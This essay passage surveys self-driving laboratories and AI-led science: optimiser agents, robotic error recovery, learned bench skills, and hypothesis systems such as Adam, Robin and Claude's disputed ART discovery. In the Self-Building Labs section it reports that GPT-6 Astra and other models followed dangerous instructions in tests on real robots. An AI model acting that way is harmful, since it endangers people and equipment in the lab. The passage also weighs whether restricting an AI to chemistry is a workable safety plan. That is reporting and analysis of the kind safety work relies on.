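All eight were general-purpose models rather than chemistry-specific ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lighter model, averaged a score of 0.40 on the function and a best yield of 92%. GLM-5.1 had the lowest score on the function but the second-highest yield, so the ranking was not consistent across the two measures. The team had developed the system's instructions with GPT-5.4, which may partly explain why that model did well.

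### Necessary or convenient

Human specialists can do this work. They set up the rival flow-chemistry campaign, and the Toronto team presents Óptima mainly as a way for scientists to run campaigns without specialist help. That could be very valuable in a laboratory where nobody knows how to program an optimiser, but the benefit is convenience and saved labour.

Fixed rules could also have made many of the changes.

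| Change | Who raised it | Could a fixed rule have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the ethanol limit | The operator | Yes, by calculating what the stock solutions allow |
| Treating failed measurements as missing | The agent | Yes, as a default setting |
| Listing only valid porous crystals | The agent, after a question | Yes, from the compatible parts already selected |
| Using the lamp's five settings | The agent | Yes, from the robot's technical description |
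| Selecting the fluorine measurement | The operator | Yes, if the program required a choice |
| Maximising yield alone | The operator | No, because it depended on what the operator wanted |
| Suggesting another detergent or a third ingredient | The agent | Only if someone had listed the alternatives |

Óptima already relies on some rules of this kind. Its optimisation service can choose the statistical model and acquisition function automatically, and the final contact-angle campaign used the defaults. The flow reactor's software rejected conditions that the equipment couldn't handle, and it wouldn't start until a technician certified that the right vials were in place.

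These rules are much easier to write after something has gone wrong. The main argument for a general model is that it can deal with problems nobody anticipated, as when the agent read the raw NMR data. But the agents also introduced errors that a well-tested template would have avoided, such as recording failures as 180°. A general model may be most useful in new kinds of campaign, with fixed rules gradually replacing it for problems that people have come to understand.

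A chemistry-only model might be able to provide much of the remaining knowledge, since suggesting another detergent or interpreting a fluorine spectrum requires only chemistry and an understanding of instruments. The agents' most important ability outside chemistry was programming, which they used to write and repair the code that ran each campaign. This could be a problem for a safety plan that restricts an AI to one domain, because programming is useful in many others.

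A restricted model might get around this by filling in a form with the variables, ranges, objectives and treatment of failures. Ordinary software could then check the form and run the campaign. Óptima's optimisation service already accepts a structured specification and can check it for errors before a campaign begins. The Toronto team didn't test a chemistry-only model in this role, so it's unclear how often such a model would need a change that the form didn't allow.

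## Handling breakdowns and the unwritten skills of the bench

Ordinary software can check the plan of a campaign when it is written as a form, but the form doesn't cover what happens to the equipment while the plan runs. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at night in 2026, when its robots work with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

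Recovering from an error takes more than restarting the robots. After a powder spill, for example, a sensor or camera has to detect the problem. Someone then has to find the cause, because a loose gripper would spill the next sample too. The powder has to be cleaned up, and someone has to decide which data are still valid, since some of it may have landed in neighbouring samples. A student working remotely can help with detection, diagnosis and judging the data, but can do the cleanup and repairs only if the robots can make the necessary movements.

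A fault that stops the work may do less harm than one that doesn't. A jammed rack wastes a night, but an undetected spill can put false results into the data the planner uses to choose later experiments.

### Copying a laser

Diagnosis and repair often rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experienced workers have and written protocols leave out. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had recently developed the laser, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from the available written descriptions alone. The groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one working.

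Some people had part of the missing knowledge without knowing it. The wire from a capacitor to one of the laser's electrodes had to be short, but circuit diagrams don't show wire length. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without realising that it mattered.

Once somebody notices that the wire's length matters, they can write a maximum length into the instructions, or a manufacturer can sell the parts already joined at the right length. Otherwise, each new builder has to learn by visiting a working laser and experimenting. Self-driving laboratories can handle bench skills in the same ways, by writing them down, designing equipment that makes them unnecessary, or having the system learn them. The first two require no general ability from the system, but the third may require a lot.

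### Removing the need for skill

Engineers have mostly tried to design laboratories so that robots don't need bench skills. The A-Lab's robots work inside closed chambers and carry samples in standard cups, so their grippers handle the same shapes in the same places. Some commercial machines were harder to automate. Early on, Gerbrand Ceder's team rigged a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Zhu and Cai observe that a laboratory can be highly integrated yet mechanically narrow. This seems true of the A-Lab, which connects many instruments but has robots that handle only a small range of objects.

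Preset checks can replace some of the skill of noticing faults. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, tested two such checks in simulation. Before a robot carried a plate, software checked that the gripper's opening was within 1 millimetre of the expected 123 millimetres, which would catch a plate held at an angle. The other check stopped the arm when the force on its wrist changed by 3 newtons. One second after a simulated collision with a drawer, the force was 7 newtons with this check and 20 without it.

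Neither check requires understanding plates or drawers. Bai and colleagues also argue that such limits must not depend on a language model refusing dangerous instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models followed them in tests on real robots.

However, a preset check can only catch a fault that affects something it measures. Some of the devices in the Toronto-led project failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell success from failure. No check identified the displaced light in Óptima's contact-angle campaign either, and a person had to find it.

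### Errors in the instructions

Software can correct some errors in the instructions before the robot moves. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a request in ordinary language into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. One of its language-model agents checks the finished procedure, either by looking for common mistakes one at a time, such as the wrong arrangement of vials, or by reviewing the whole procedure up to five times. The developers added this agent because the models could stop following their instructions during long conversations.

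The team tested the system on five tasks, from preparing calibration samples to running timed reactions on several plates. It compared the steps in each procedure with a correct version that people had written, using the score

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the system's steps that are correct, and R is the share of the required steps it included. The system scored 0.89 on difficult multi-step syntheses. If P and R were equal, about one of every nine steps it wrote would be wrong, and about one of every nine required steps would be missing. The system used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer models might well do better.

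This score measures the written procedure, so it is no evidence that the system could handle a blocked pipette or a spill. The missing reagent transfer that AutoDNA corrected was also an error in code. Even within software, *AutoLabs* uses conventional programming with fixed rules for the final step of translating the procedure into the robot's file format, because a language model can make mistakes in such a long file.

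Google's VERID system can catch some physically impossible steps before an experiment begins. It keeps a digital model of the laboratory's plates, pipette tips and liquid levels, and tests every set of commands on a copy of this model before the robot runs them (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*). In one trial, an agent planned to lower eight tips into a trough together. The simulation rejected the plan because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead, which solved this problem but introduced a physical error that the model didn't represent.

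### Faults in the liquid

When the robot measured out dye after this mixing, samples from channel 8 absorbed 28–47% less light than expected. Channel 8 looked faulty, since it seemed to be delivering too little dye. To find the cause, the agent stopped the procedure and designed a diagnostic experiment:

1. It repeated the measurement with dry tips on all eight channels, and they all delivered nearly the same amount.
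2. It mixed the dye with channels 1 to 7 again, and the low reading on channel 8 returned.
3. It mixed with channels 2 to 8 instead, and the low reading moved to channel 1.

The channel with the low reading was the accurate one. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples. This added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended dose of 12, an error of 41%.

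The diagnosis also changed which data were judged valid. Without it, a laboratory might have discarded the readings from channel 8 and kept the seven wrong ones. Repeating the original experiment would have made that mistake seem justified.

In another trial, the agent noticed the problem but a person found the cause. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of four dyes at each of 11 steps, but the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched a video taken through the side of the plate and saw that the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected. Some tips were pressing against the floor, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed the liquid vertically, and the dilution factors improved to between 1.92 and 1.99.

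Both trials were also interrupted. In one, communication failed while the robot was diluting the last of four dyes, and in the other an instrument reported an error after the pipetting finished. VERID's model still had a record of each well, so the agent could continue without repeating the completed steps. This ability is narrow but valuable, as long as the record matches what is in the wells.

These demonstrations show that an agent can find a material fault by experiment when it has accurate records and can control one factor at a time. They don't give a success rate for diagnosis, because they were selected examples using food dye and water.

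CRESt, an earlier system for discovering catalysts, used cameras and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to look for the causes of irreproducible results. The model checked the camera feeds for small deviations and suggested corrections to the researchers. In *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI*, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that CRESt made more than 900 compositions and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. They credit the monitoring with improving reproducibility. But they don't report how often the model's diagnoses were right, so it is unclear how much of the troubleshooting still depended on the researchers.

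### Retrying, repairing and stopping

Repeating a failed step can make an experiment worse. If a robot spills half of a liquid transfer and then repeats the whole transfer, the sample could end up with too much liquid. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot system, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that retries a failed step only if the sample and equipment still meet the step's conditions. If they don't, the system looks for a skill that can restore those conditions, such as straightening a tube before tightening its cap, and it stops if there is no valid way to continue.

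The team tested two tasks with a real robot. In the shorter one, the robot added liquid to a cell-culture plate and put the plate in an incubator. In the longer one, it took the plate out and washed it. The table compares runs with and without recovery and shows how much teaching each task needed beforehand.

| | Loading the plate | Washing the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 31 |
| Complete successes without recovery | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
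| Complete successes with recovery | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Demonstrations by people | 180 | 54 |
| Time that people spent on teaching | 360 minutes | 114 minutes |

The gain on either task alone could be partly luck, but the team got similar results in a separate set of 40 runs per task and condition. Across both sets and both tasks, 81 of 180 runs succeeded without recovery and 109 of 180 succeeded with it. This difference is about three standard errors, so recovery almost certainly helped.

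The robot's individual skills were much more reliable than its complete runs. In 1,250 separate tests of 25 skills, the average success rate was 96.9%. As with AutoDNA's long strands, small failure rates add up over many steps. If each step succeeded independently at this average rate, the chances of completing the two tasks would be

0.969²⁰ ≈ 53% and 0.969³¹ ≈ 38%.

These rough estimates are close to the 54% and 40% that the team measured without recovery. Finishing the 31-step task nine times out of ten without recovery would require each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time. A laboratory that runs all night therefore needs extremely reliable skills, a good way to recover from failures, or a person on call.

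Most of the remaining failures were physical. In the 40-run set, 33 runs with recovery were unsuccessful. Zhang and colleagues attribute 16 of these to alignment or contact and nine to the state of the liquid. The rest involved timing or the transition from one step to the next. Four runs completed every step and failed only the final checks, so a system that recorded success whenever its commands finished would have accepted all four.

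The robot made these recoveries without human help, but people had already taught it through demonstrations, using virtual reality equipment or a 3D mouse. This is similar to learning from someone who has a working laser. The teaching carried over well to the plate-washing task, which needed 24 skills. The robot reused 17 of them unchanged, revised two and acquired five. During the test runs, however, it could use only skills it already had, so a run ended if a repair required a new one.

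### Learning from practice

In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm at Peking University learn from its own trials to pour liquid from a test tube into a beaker on a balance. People learn by feel to stop pouring slightly early, because some liquid is still on its way. LabEvolver practised pouring 20 grams of water 40 times and adjusted three numbers. Two controlled the speed of the robot's wrist, and the third set how far below the target weight it began to stop pouring.

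Over three test pours, LabEvolver's average error was 0.08 grams, compared with 0.13 grams for a hand-tuned controller. Three pours are too few to be sure that LabEvolver was more accurate. It also took about half as long. The system then adapted the settings to water, sugar solution and olive oil at target weights from 10 to 40 grams. With the adapted settings, it came within 0.2 grams of the target in 41 of 43 tests.

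LabEvolver also stores lessons in words, for example that a starting pH of 7.74 calls for about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. In a physical test, the robot had to bring a solution to pH 5, with each of three language models tried as the planner. It took 13 minutes on average with memory of earlier trials and 25 minutes without. Wang and colleagues report only one run for each model and condition, and most of the time saved came from a single model, so the average could change considerably with more runs.

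The simulated results are much more extensive but less relevant to laboratories. They come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Across 500 of these tasks, LabEvolver succeeded 91.4% of the time within 20 steps, compared with 76.2% for a standard agent without the memory. This is good evidence that remembered lessons can improve an agent's choices, but the simulation doesn't test whether a robot can carry out physical steps such as pouring oil.

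People also designed the basic skills and safety rules that LabEvolver adjusts and combines. For example, they defined what pouring was and which numbers could change before the robot learned to pour well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on predesigned skills and rules may limit LabEvolver's response to unfamiliar operations and new kinds of failure.

### Agents that write robot skills

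The agents in Self-Building Labs have more freedom to create the skills themselves. GPT-6 Astra receives a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a way to control the laboratory's devices, and builds a digital copy of the equipment. It plans the robot's movements with this copy, then tries them on the real machines once a person has approved them.

One of the hardest skills was opening the drawer of a chromatography instrument, which separates the chemicals in a sample. The manufacturer had designed the drawer for human hands, with a spring-loaded lock. People first attached magnets to the drawer and the gripper so the robot could pull the drawer open. They also supplied measurements, and square markers on the instrument helped the cameras locate it.

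In physical trials, the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open, and the force readings showed when this happened. The agent then tried other movements in the digital copy. It ended up using the magnets only to start the drawer moving, then hooking a finger behind the front panel to pull it the rest of the way.

Putting a plate into a tight holder required similar feedback. The cameras and digital copy weren't accurate enough for the last millimetre, so the robot lowers the plate until it touches something. If it touches too high, the robot tries small sideways movements until the force drops, then continues downwards, as a person might do by feel.

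The agent stores a successful procedure as a Python script with sensor conditions and instructions for handling certain failures. The script normally runs without the language model, which takes over only when conditions fall outside those the script covers. Bai and colleagues chose this arrangement because having the model reason about each movement was too slow for a chemical experiment.

The team's main physical test was making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, in a 96-well plate. The agent issued 236 liquid-handling commands and coordinated 19 robotic stages to seal the plate and load it into an optical reader. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans, according to the project page by Bai and colleagues, and people prepared the chemical solutions by hand. Other demonstrations, including moving a rack of six vials between workstations and carrying a sample through a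 whole building, took place only in simulation.

The physical run shows that an agent can assemble a working procedure from unfamiliar equipment, but a single run can't establish how reliable that procedure is. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether stored skills reduce the human help needed for new tasks. People still had to intervene when agents kept disagreeing. On a separate flow-chemistry platform, an operator also had to help determine how far to insert a needle into a vial, because the cameras couldn't show its depth.

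### Where the skill ends up

In these projects, learning at the bench is often a temporary stage. The system or its operators find out what works, then store it in a simpler form.

| Bench skill | How the laboratory acquired it | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a machine made for people | Engineers built a fake finger | A fixed movement |
| Keeping a pipette tip off the bottom of a well | An operator found the fault on video | A clearance of 1.5 millimetres |
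| Stopping a pour in time | A robot practised | Three numbers for each liquid and target weight |
| Handling plates, lids and tubes | People demonstrated the movements | Recorded movements or a trained robot model |
| Opening a locked drawer | An agent experimented, with fittings and measurements from people | A script with force readings as a reference |

Laboratories are removing the need for much tacit knowledge through design and writing down much of the rest. Robots are also learning some skills directly, but usually after people have chosen the equipment, limited the task or supplied demonstrations. Routine experiments can then run with little general reasoning. Laboratories need more of it when the equipment changes or when they encounter a fault that no script covers.

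An AI restricted to chemistry could most easily use a laboratory with standard containers and tested scripts, because it could choose experiments and leave the robots' movements to existing software. If it had to develop the scripts itself, it would need skills well outside chemistry, including programming and an understanding of images, forces and machinery. A separate robotics system or technicians could supply these skills, but a laboratory that relied on technicians would have to wait for someone to respond when the robots stopped at night.

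Technicians may be especially hard to replace when an invention requires new apparatus, because scripts and standard parts can only include details that somebody has already recognised as important. At first, nobody recognised that the length of a wire in the TEA laser mattered, so a laboratory that followed the written instructions exactly could still have built a laser that didn't work.

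## Choosing the question and explaining the result

When an optimiser finds a good recipe, chemists know that it works, but not which part of it matters or whether it would still work with a different catalyst. Similarly, someone who copied a TEA laser could end up with a working machine without knowing why it worked. An explanation predicts the results of experiments nobody has run, so a laboratory can test it by running them.

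Testing an explanation also calls for different experiments. Suppose chemists think that a detergent improves a photocatalyst by keeping its particles apart. They should try another substance that separates the particles, and leave the detergent out to check that performance drops. Expected improvement would give the second experiment a score close to zero, because the mixture without detergent would almost certainly not beat the current best.

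According to King, whose team built both robot scientists, Eve mainly searched efficiently for promising drug compounds, while Adam chose experiments to decide between competing explanations.

### Adam and the missing genes of yeast

Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists had reason to think that yeast made these enzymes but didn't know which genes coded for them. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* describes how the researchers gave Adam a freezer full of yeast strains and a database about yeast genes and enzymes, then asked it to match genes to particular enzymes. According to The Scientist, Scientific American and King's survey, the cycle ran roughly as follows:

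1. Bioinformatics software, which analyses genetic data, proposed that a certain gene coded for a certain enzyme.
2. Adam deduced what would follow if this were true, using a logical model of yeast metabolism, the network of chemical reactions in the cell.
3. It chose experiments for which rival hypotheses predicted different results.
4. Other software wrote the protocols, and robots carried them out.
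5. Adam interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

A hypothetical case shows why the third step matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that gene A codes for an enzyme and a 40% chance that gene B does. Growing ordinary yeast can't help to decide, because both hypotheses predict the same growth. A strain without gene A is more informative. If A codes for the enzyme, the strain has a 90% chance of growing slowly, and if B does, the chance is only 10%. When the strain does grow slowly, the probability that A is the right gene rises to

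(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

Normal growth would lower it to about 14%. The experiment is useful whichever way it turns out.

Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about the genes for 13 enzymes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so random guesses would almost never have been right. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that the researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

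One of Adam's conclusions was that three genes code for an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. The link between the genes and the enzyme may have been hard to spot because a strain that loses one of the genes still has the other two. People, rather than Adam, worked out why biologists had missed such links. The University of Cambridge credits this work to Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, who also helped build the logical model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

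Adam shows that a narrow system can form and test hypotheses when people have encoded the subject for it. All its hypotheses had the same form: a particular gene codes for a particular enzyme. With 6,000 genes and 13 enzymes, there were 78,000 possible hypotheses, a large search space but one that people had defined. Adam could discover that a gene had an unexpected function, but it could not conclude that matching genes to enzymes was the wrong way to approach a problem. That would require inventing concepts its designers never specified, which King calls an unresolved challenge for machine discovery.

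### Robin and hypotheses from the literature

Hypotheses can also come from published papers. King describes how Don Swanson combined findings from separate sets of papers in 1986. Some linked fish oil to blood thickness, and others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. No paper had linked fish oil directly to Raynaud's, so Swanson proposed the link.

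Language models can search for such connections without anyone first translating the papers into logic. Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published Robin, a system of language-model agents, in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Its agents chose a disease mechanism to target, proposed drugs that might act on it and analysed the data, while people did the bench work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of the agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments.

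Finch can interpret data from flow cytometry and RNA sequencing. Flow cytometry measures the light that individual cells scatter or emit, which can show whether a drug has changed them. RNA sequencing shows which genes are active and can suggest how the drug caused the change. Finding the most effective drug requires only measurements of each drug's effect, but explaining how it works also requires evidence about the mechanism.

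In a commentary that accompanied the paper, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw Robin and another system as signs of a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". AI can be involved in every step without carrying out every step, and people still had to turn Robin's proposals into experiments with real cells.

A hypothesis drawn from the literature also may not be original. Swanson could claim a new connection because nobody had published it, although the evidence for each half was already in print. A drug proposal needs to be checked against earlier papers for the same link between drug and disease, just as the A-Lab's compounds needed to be compared with the older chemical literature. If an earlier paper made the link, the system didn't originate the idea, though it may still have done useful work by finding it and getting it tested.

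### Claude and the repeated DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, crediting its language model with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. It is a bacterial defence against viruses, and scientists turned it into a gene-editing tool.

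Anthropic's scientists were interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that conventional software sorts genes by features that researchers choose in advance, so it misses anomalies outside those features. Human experts can notice these anomalies but can't read billions of sequences. The team wanted to know whether a language model could notice them at that scale.

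According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the instructions were to look for new reverse-transcriptase systems, using undescribed neighbouring genes as a clue. They didn't mention repeated DNA. Nearly 950 agents worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20.

During the search, a supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the sequence directly as a string of letters and found a short motif that repeated. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for people to assess. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and an array of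 3 to 21 repeats. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

Ordinary software can find repeated DNA if someone thinks to look for it. Anthropic claims that Claude recognised repeats as important when nobody had listed them as a feature, which an optimiser limited to given variables couldn't do.

There is much less evidence for what ART does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. The team found many small RNA molecules from the repeated region in data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA made during a phage infection. Anthropic's scientists then put this region into *E. coli* and again detected small RNAs. Neither check shows that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs.

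The comparison with CRISPR is also limited. ART has no nearby genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Claude noticed an anomaly and people found some evidence that it matters, but nobody has yet tested an explanation of how ART works.

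### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim within days. He told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems, which they call "jumbotrons", for four years without publishing their findings (republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a 2023 patent filing.

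Mestre had also used Claude heavily in this research. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and his group shared its unpublished analysis of the same 2022 infection data. He is concerned that Anthropic may have used this information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the ART system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It had never claimed that the enzyme itself was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill. That paper also described a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic said Claude's contribution was connecting the enzyme with the array and the partner protein. Mestre says his group made this connection more than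 a year earlier.

The evidence favours Mestre as the first to know. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that his group had discussed these systems with Mestre for years, and the New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the research. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement because that statement concerns published work.

It is harder to tell whether Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre thinks the agents were suspiciously quick to find something so rare and hard to distinguish from random DNA, and he was struck that they used the same infection data. But he accepts that coincidences happen and says he can't be sure Anthropic relied on his work. Anyone looking for RNA from these phages might well choose those data.

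Anthropic's best evidence is the record of the search. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and that some signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that the agent noticed the repeats in the sequence it was given, but something learned in training could still have made this group of genes seem worth examining. The patent filing is another possible source, since such filings normally become public, although the New York Times mentions only its enzymes, not the repeats.

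To help settle this, researchers could run the same search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings. They could also insert artificial repeats beside ordinary genes and check whether the agents notice them, much as the shuffled-outcome test changed the data to separate learning from recall. If Claude passed, its discovery would be good evidence that it can notice anomalies, even though Mestre had seen this one first.

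### The execution loop and the reasoning loop

Tan, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *From execution loop to reasoning loop in autonomous materials research* that automated laboratories have largely closed the execution loop, which runs experiments and uses the results to find better settings. They argue that the reasoning loop "has not yet begun". This second loop turns observations into hypotheses about mechanisms, uses those hypotheses to choose experiments, and revises them when the results disagree.

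They set three conditions for a reasoning loop. It needs to represent mechanisms in a form it can revise and apply to other materials, such as a causal graph, a set of rules or a hypothesis in ordinary language. Physical and chemical constraints must shape its proposals while it generates them, because language models can confidently suggest compounds whose charges don't balance. It also has to carry knowledge, including what failed, from one experiment or task to another.

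Their main example is a layered catalyst of nickel and iron for splitting seawater. When chemists add tungsten-containing ions, an X-ray diffraction peak moves to a lower angle. The distance d between the layers follows from

d = λ / (2 sin θ),

where λ is the X-ray wavelength and θ is half the angle at which the peak appears. With a typical wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, for instance, a shift from 11.5° to 10.5° would mean that the spacing had grown from about 7.7 to 8.4 ångströms. An optimiser would record only that the new recipe performs better. A reasoning loop would infer that the ions had entered the gaps and pushed the layers apart, then look for other ions with a suitable size and charge.

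The example also shows how easily an explanation can go beyond the data. The peak shift is good evidence that the layers moved apart. Tan and colleagues also propose that the wider gaps let in hydroxide and reduce interference from chloride, but the shift alone can't establish either claim. A system that stored the whole explanation as established fact could carry a mistake into its next project.

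Tan and colleagues judged ten systems against their conditions. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist run by language models, failed the first condition because it took its experimental designs from the literature and formed no hypotheses from its observations. It could call on quantum-mechanical calculations, but the text the model wrote afterwards could override them. FlowER was the strongest on constraints. It models organic reactions and tracks electrons so that its predictions always conserve charge, but it isn't part of any experimental loop.

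Adam, which was not among the ten, meets much of the standard. Its logical model represented mechanisms, its deductions had to follow from that model, and it revised its beliefs after each experiment. *The Automation of Science* describes a formal record of the research, with more than 10,000 units in ten levels. It is less clear whether Adam could have applied what it learned to another organism. Tan and colleagues write about materials, where chemists have no map of the possible reactions as complete as Adam's model, but a narrow reasoning loop clearly existed by 2009.

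The A-Lab is a counterexample from materials research. Its planner, ARROWS³, reasoned about which powders had reacted and applied what it learned to other targets, but only within a human-written theory that it could not revise.

Robin has the opposite strengths. It can express a mechanism in ordinary language, which Tan and colleagues accept as a valid form, and Finch's analysis of new data can redirect the next experiment, so Robin seems to meet much of the first condition. But searching papers can't guarantee that a proposal obeys physical constraints, and proposing a good follow-up within one project is easier than applying what was learned to another disease. Unlike Adam, which could work only on what people had encoded, language models don't need that encoding, but they can't guarantee consistency as Adam's logic did.

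### Broader questions, chosen by people

The questions have become broader along with the models.

| System | What people asked for | What the system chose | What people did in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | The genes for certain yeast enzymes | Pairs of genes and enzymes to test, and the experiments | Supplied the strains and repeated tests by hand |
| Robin | A treatment for a disease | A mechanism, candidate drugs and follow-up experiments | Carried out the experiments |
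| Claude | New kinds of reverse-transcriptase system | Which candidates to examine, and the repeats as the feature of interest | Carried out all the experiments |

Adam's instructions fixed the form of every answer. Anthropic, according to Scripps News, prompted its agents for "interesting new examples", so the agents had to decide what counted as interesting. The scientists gave them some guidance by providing five known reverse transcriptases to start from. People had also chosen this family of enzymes to search, and they decided to take ART into the laboratory.

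In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes leaving more of the choice of problem to Claude by letting it look for ones that suited its abilities. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but, at first, scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

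His experience fits King's view that people are still better at picking questions that are important, not just tractable. But his experience comes from a single project, and the models are improving quickly, so the gap may not last. The experts' contribution was also fairly specialised. An ecologist can tell whether a calculation would interest other ecologists without knowing much about anything else, so an AI restricted to ecology might learn to do the same. Deciding to look for gene-editing tools instead of studying ecology is different because it depends on what people need. In all these projects, people made that kind of choice before the system started work.
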